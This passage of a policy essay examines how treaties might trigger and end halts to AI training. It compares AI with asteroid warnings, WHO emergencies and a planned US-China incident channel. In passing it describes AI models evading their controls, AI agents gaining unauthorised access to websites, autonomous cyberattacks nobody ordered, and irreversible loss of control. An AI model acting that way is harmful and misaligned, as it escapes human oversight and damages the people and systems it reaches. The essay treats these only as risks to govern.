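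An AI halt under a treaty might last for years, and its cost limits how sensitive the trigger can be. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) can send out a notice at a 1 per cent chance of impact because a false alarm costs almost nothing. If an AI halt cost 100 billion dollars and were triggered at the same level of risk, there would be on average 99 false alarms for each real one, at a total cost of about 10 trillion dollars. The halts would still be worthwhile if a catastrophe would do far more damage than that. But governments that doubt the danger wouldn't agree, and even sympathetic ones might stop complying after the second or third false alarm.

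The usual answer is to make measures more burdensome as the evidence gets stronger. A first level could require notification and extra tests, a second could freeze the largest training runs, and a third could halt training in every signatory state. This would avoid the all-or-nothing choice that made some of the WHO's advisers hesitate over COVID-19, though it would also create more boundaries to argue over.

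An AI halt would cost rich companies and their governments money every day, whereas the polio emergency costs little to renew, so a halt with no rule for ending it would probably end too early. One possible safeguard is to let training resume only after a model passes an agreed test, such as several independent teams trying and failing to get it to evade its controls. Nobody has shown that such a test would be reliable. A reliable test would give companies a reason to pay for the research needed to pass it, which a fixed-length halt would not.

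### A hotline without a threshold

The newest official step covers only notification. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in September 2026, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House calls the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese government calls it AI. InfoCom, a Greek technology site, reported that the channel had no start date and nobody had specified which incidents it covers or what each side must share.

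Experts interviewed by VOA suggested different conditions. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack shutting down a hospital. Triolo's condition would have covered the Hugging Face attack, but Chan's probably would not have. Neither clearly covers the Medicare incident, because it happened in Australia and a channel between two governments creates no duty to a third. The Early Notification Convention avoids that gap by protecting any state that an accident could affect.

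Triolo also pointed out that each government would first need a law requiring its own companies to report serious incidents, since it can only pass on those it knows about. The channel is vague but could still be useful. The hotline between Washington and Moscow, set up after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, carried no obligations either, but it gave leaders a way to explain an accident before the other side took it for an attack. An autonomous cyberattack that nobody ordered would also need to be explained quickly.

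A fuller agreement may depend on a disaster. Chatham House argues that rapid progress may become possible only when the consequences of inaction are too serious to ignore, citing the nuclear safety agreements that followed Chernobyl. It therefore recommends drafting treaties now and keeping them ready. American officials had drafted a proposal to cut hydrofluorocarbons, a group of strong greenhouse gases, years before governments adopted it in 2016.

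That advice fits accidents that people survive and learn from, but it fits loss of control less well. The first serious case might be irreversible, and a treaty triggered by it would then come too late. Smaller failures may provide the shock instead. The incidents of summer 2026 led to a hotline and several temporary pauses, but no treaty.

### Easier in some ways, harder in others

AI has some advantages over the older cases. Only a few companies train the most capable models, so a halt would involve far fewer people than a quarantine or a fishing ban. Developers also test their models before release, so evidence of danger can exist before any harm does, whereas the WHO usually starts with people who are already ill. Restraint could also benefit a government directly, because a company that loses control of a model may well do its first damage at home, while a fishing state that cuts its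 catch mostly helps other states. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that Xi said in September that AI must always stay under human control, and he has reasons to mean it that have nothing to do with the United States.

Governments' interest in preventing a loss of control over AI only helps if they believe in the danger, and many don't. The scientists advising ICCAT and the astronomers tracking the asteroid 2024 YR4 used agreed methods for estimating risk, but AI researchers have no agreed method for estimating the risk of losing control. A government can therefore reject a finding that rests on disputed tests without looking unreasonable.

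Delay would also be a bigger problem for AI triggers. The WHO took 30 days to declare an emergency over COVID-19 and 350 days over Ebola in Kivu. If AI time horizons double every four months, they would grow by about a fifth in 30 days and sevenfold in 350. Public health officials could still contain Ebola after the delay, though many people died. If a halt in AI training came that late, the dangerous models would already exist, and nobody could recall any whose weights had been published.
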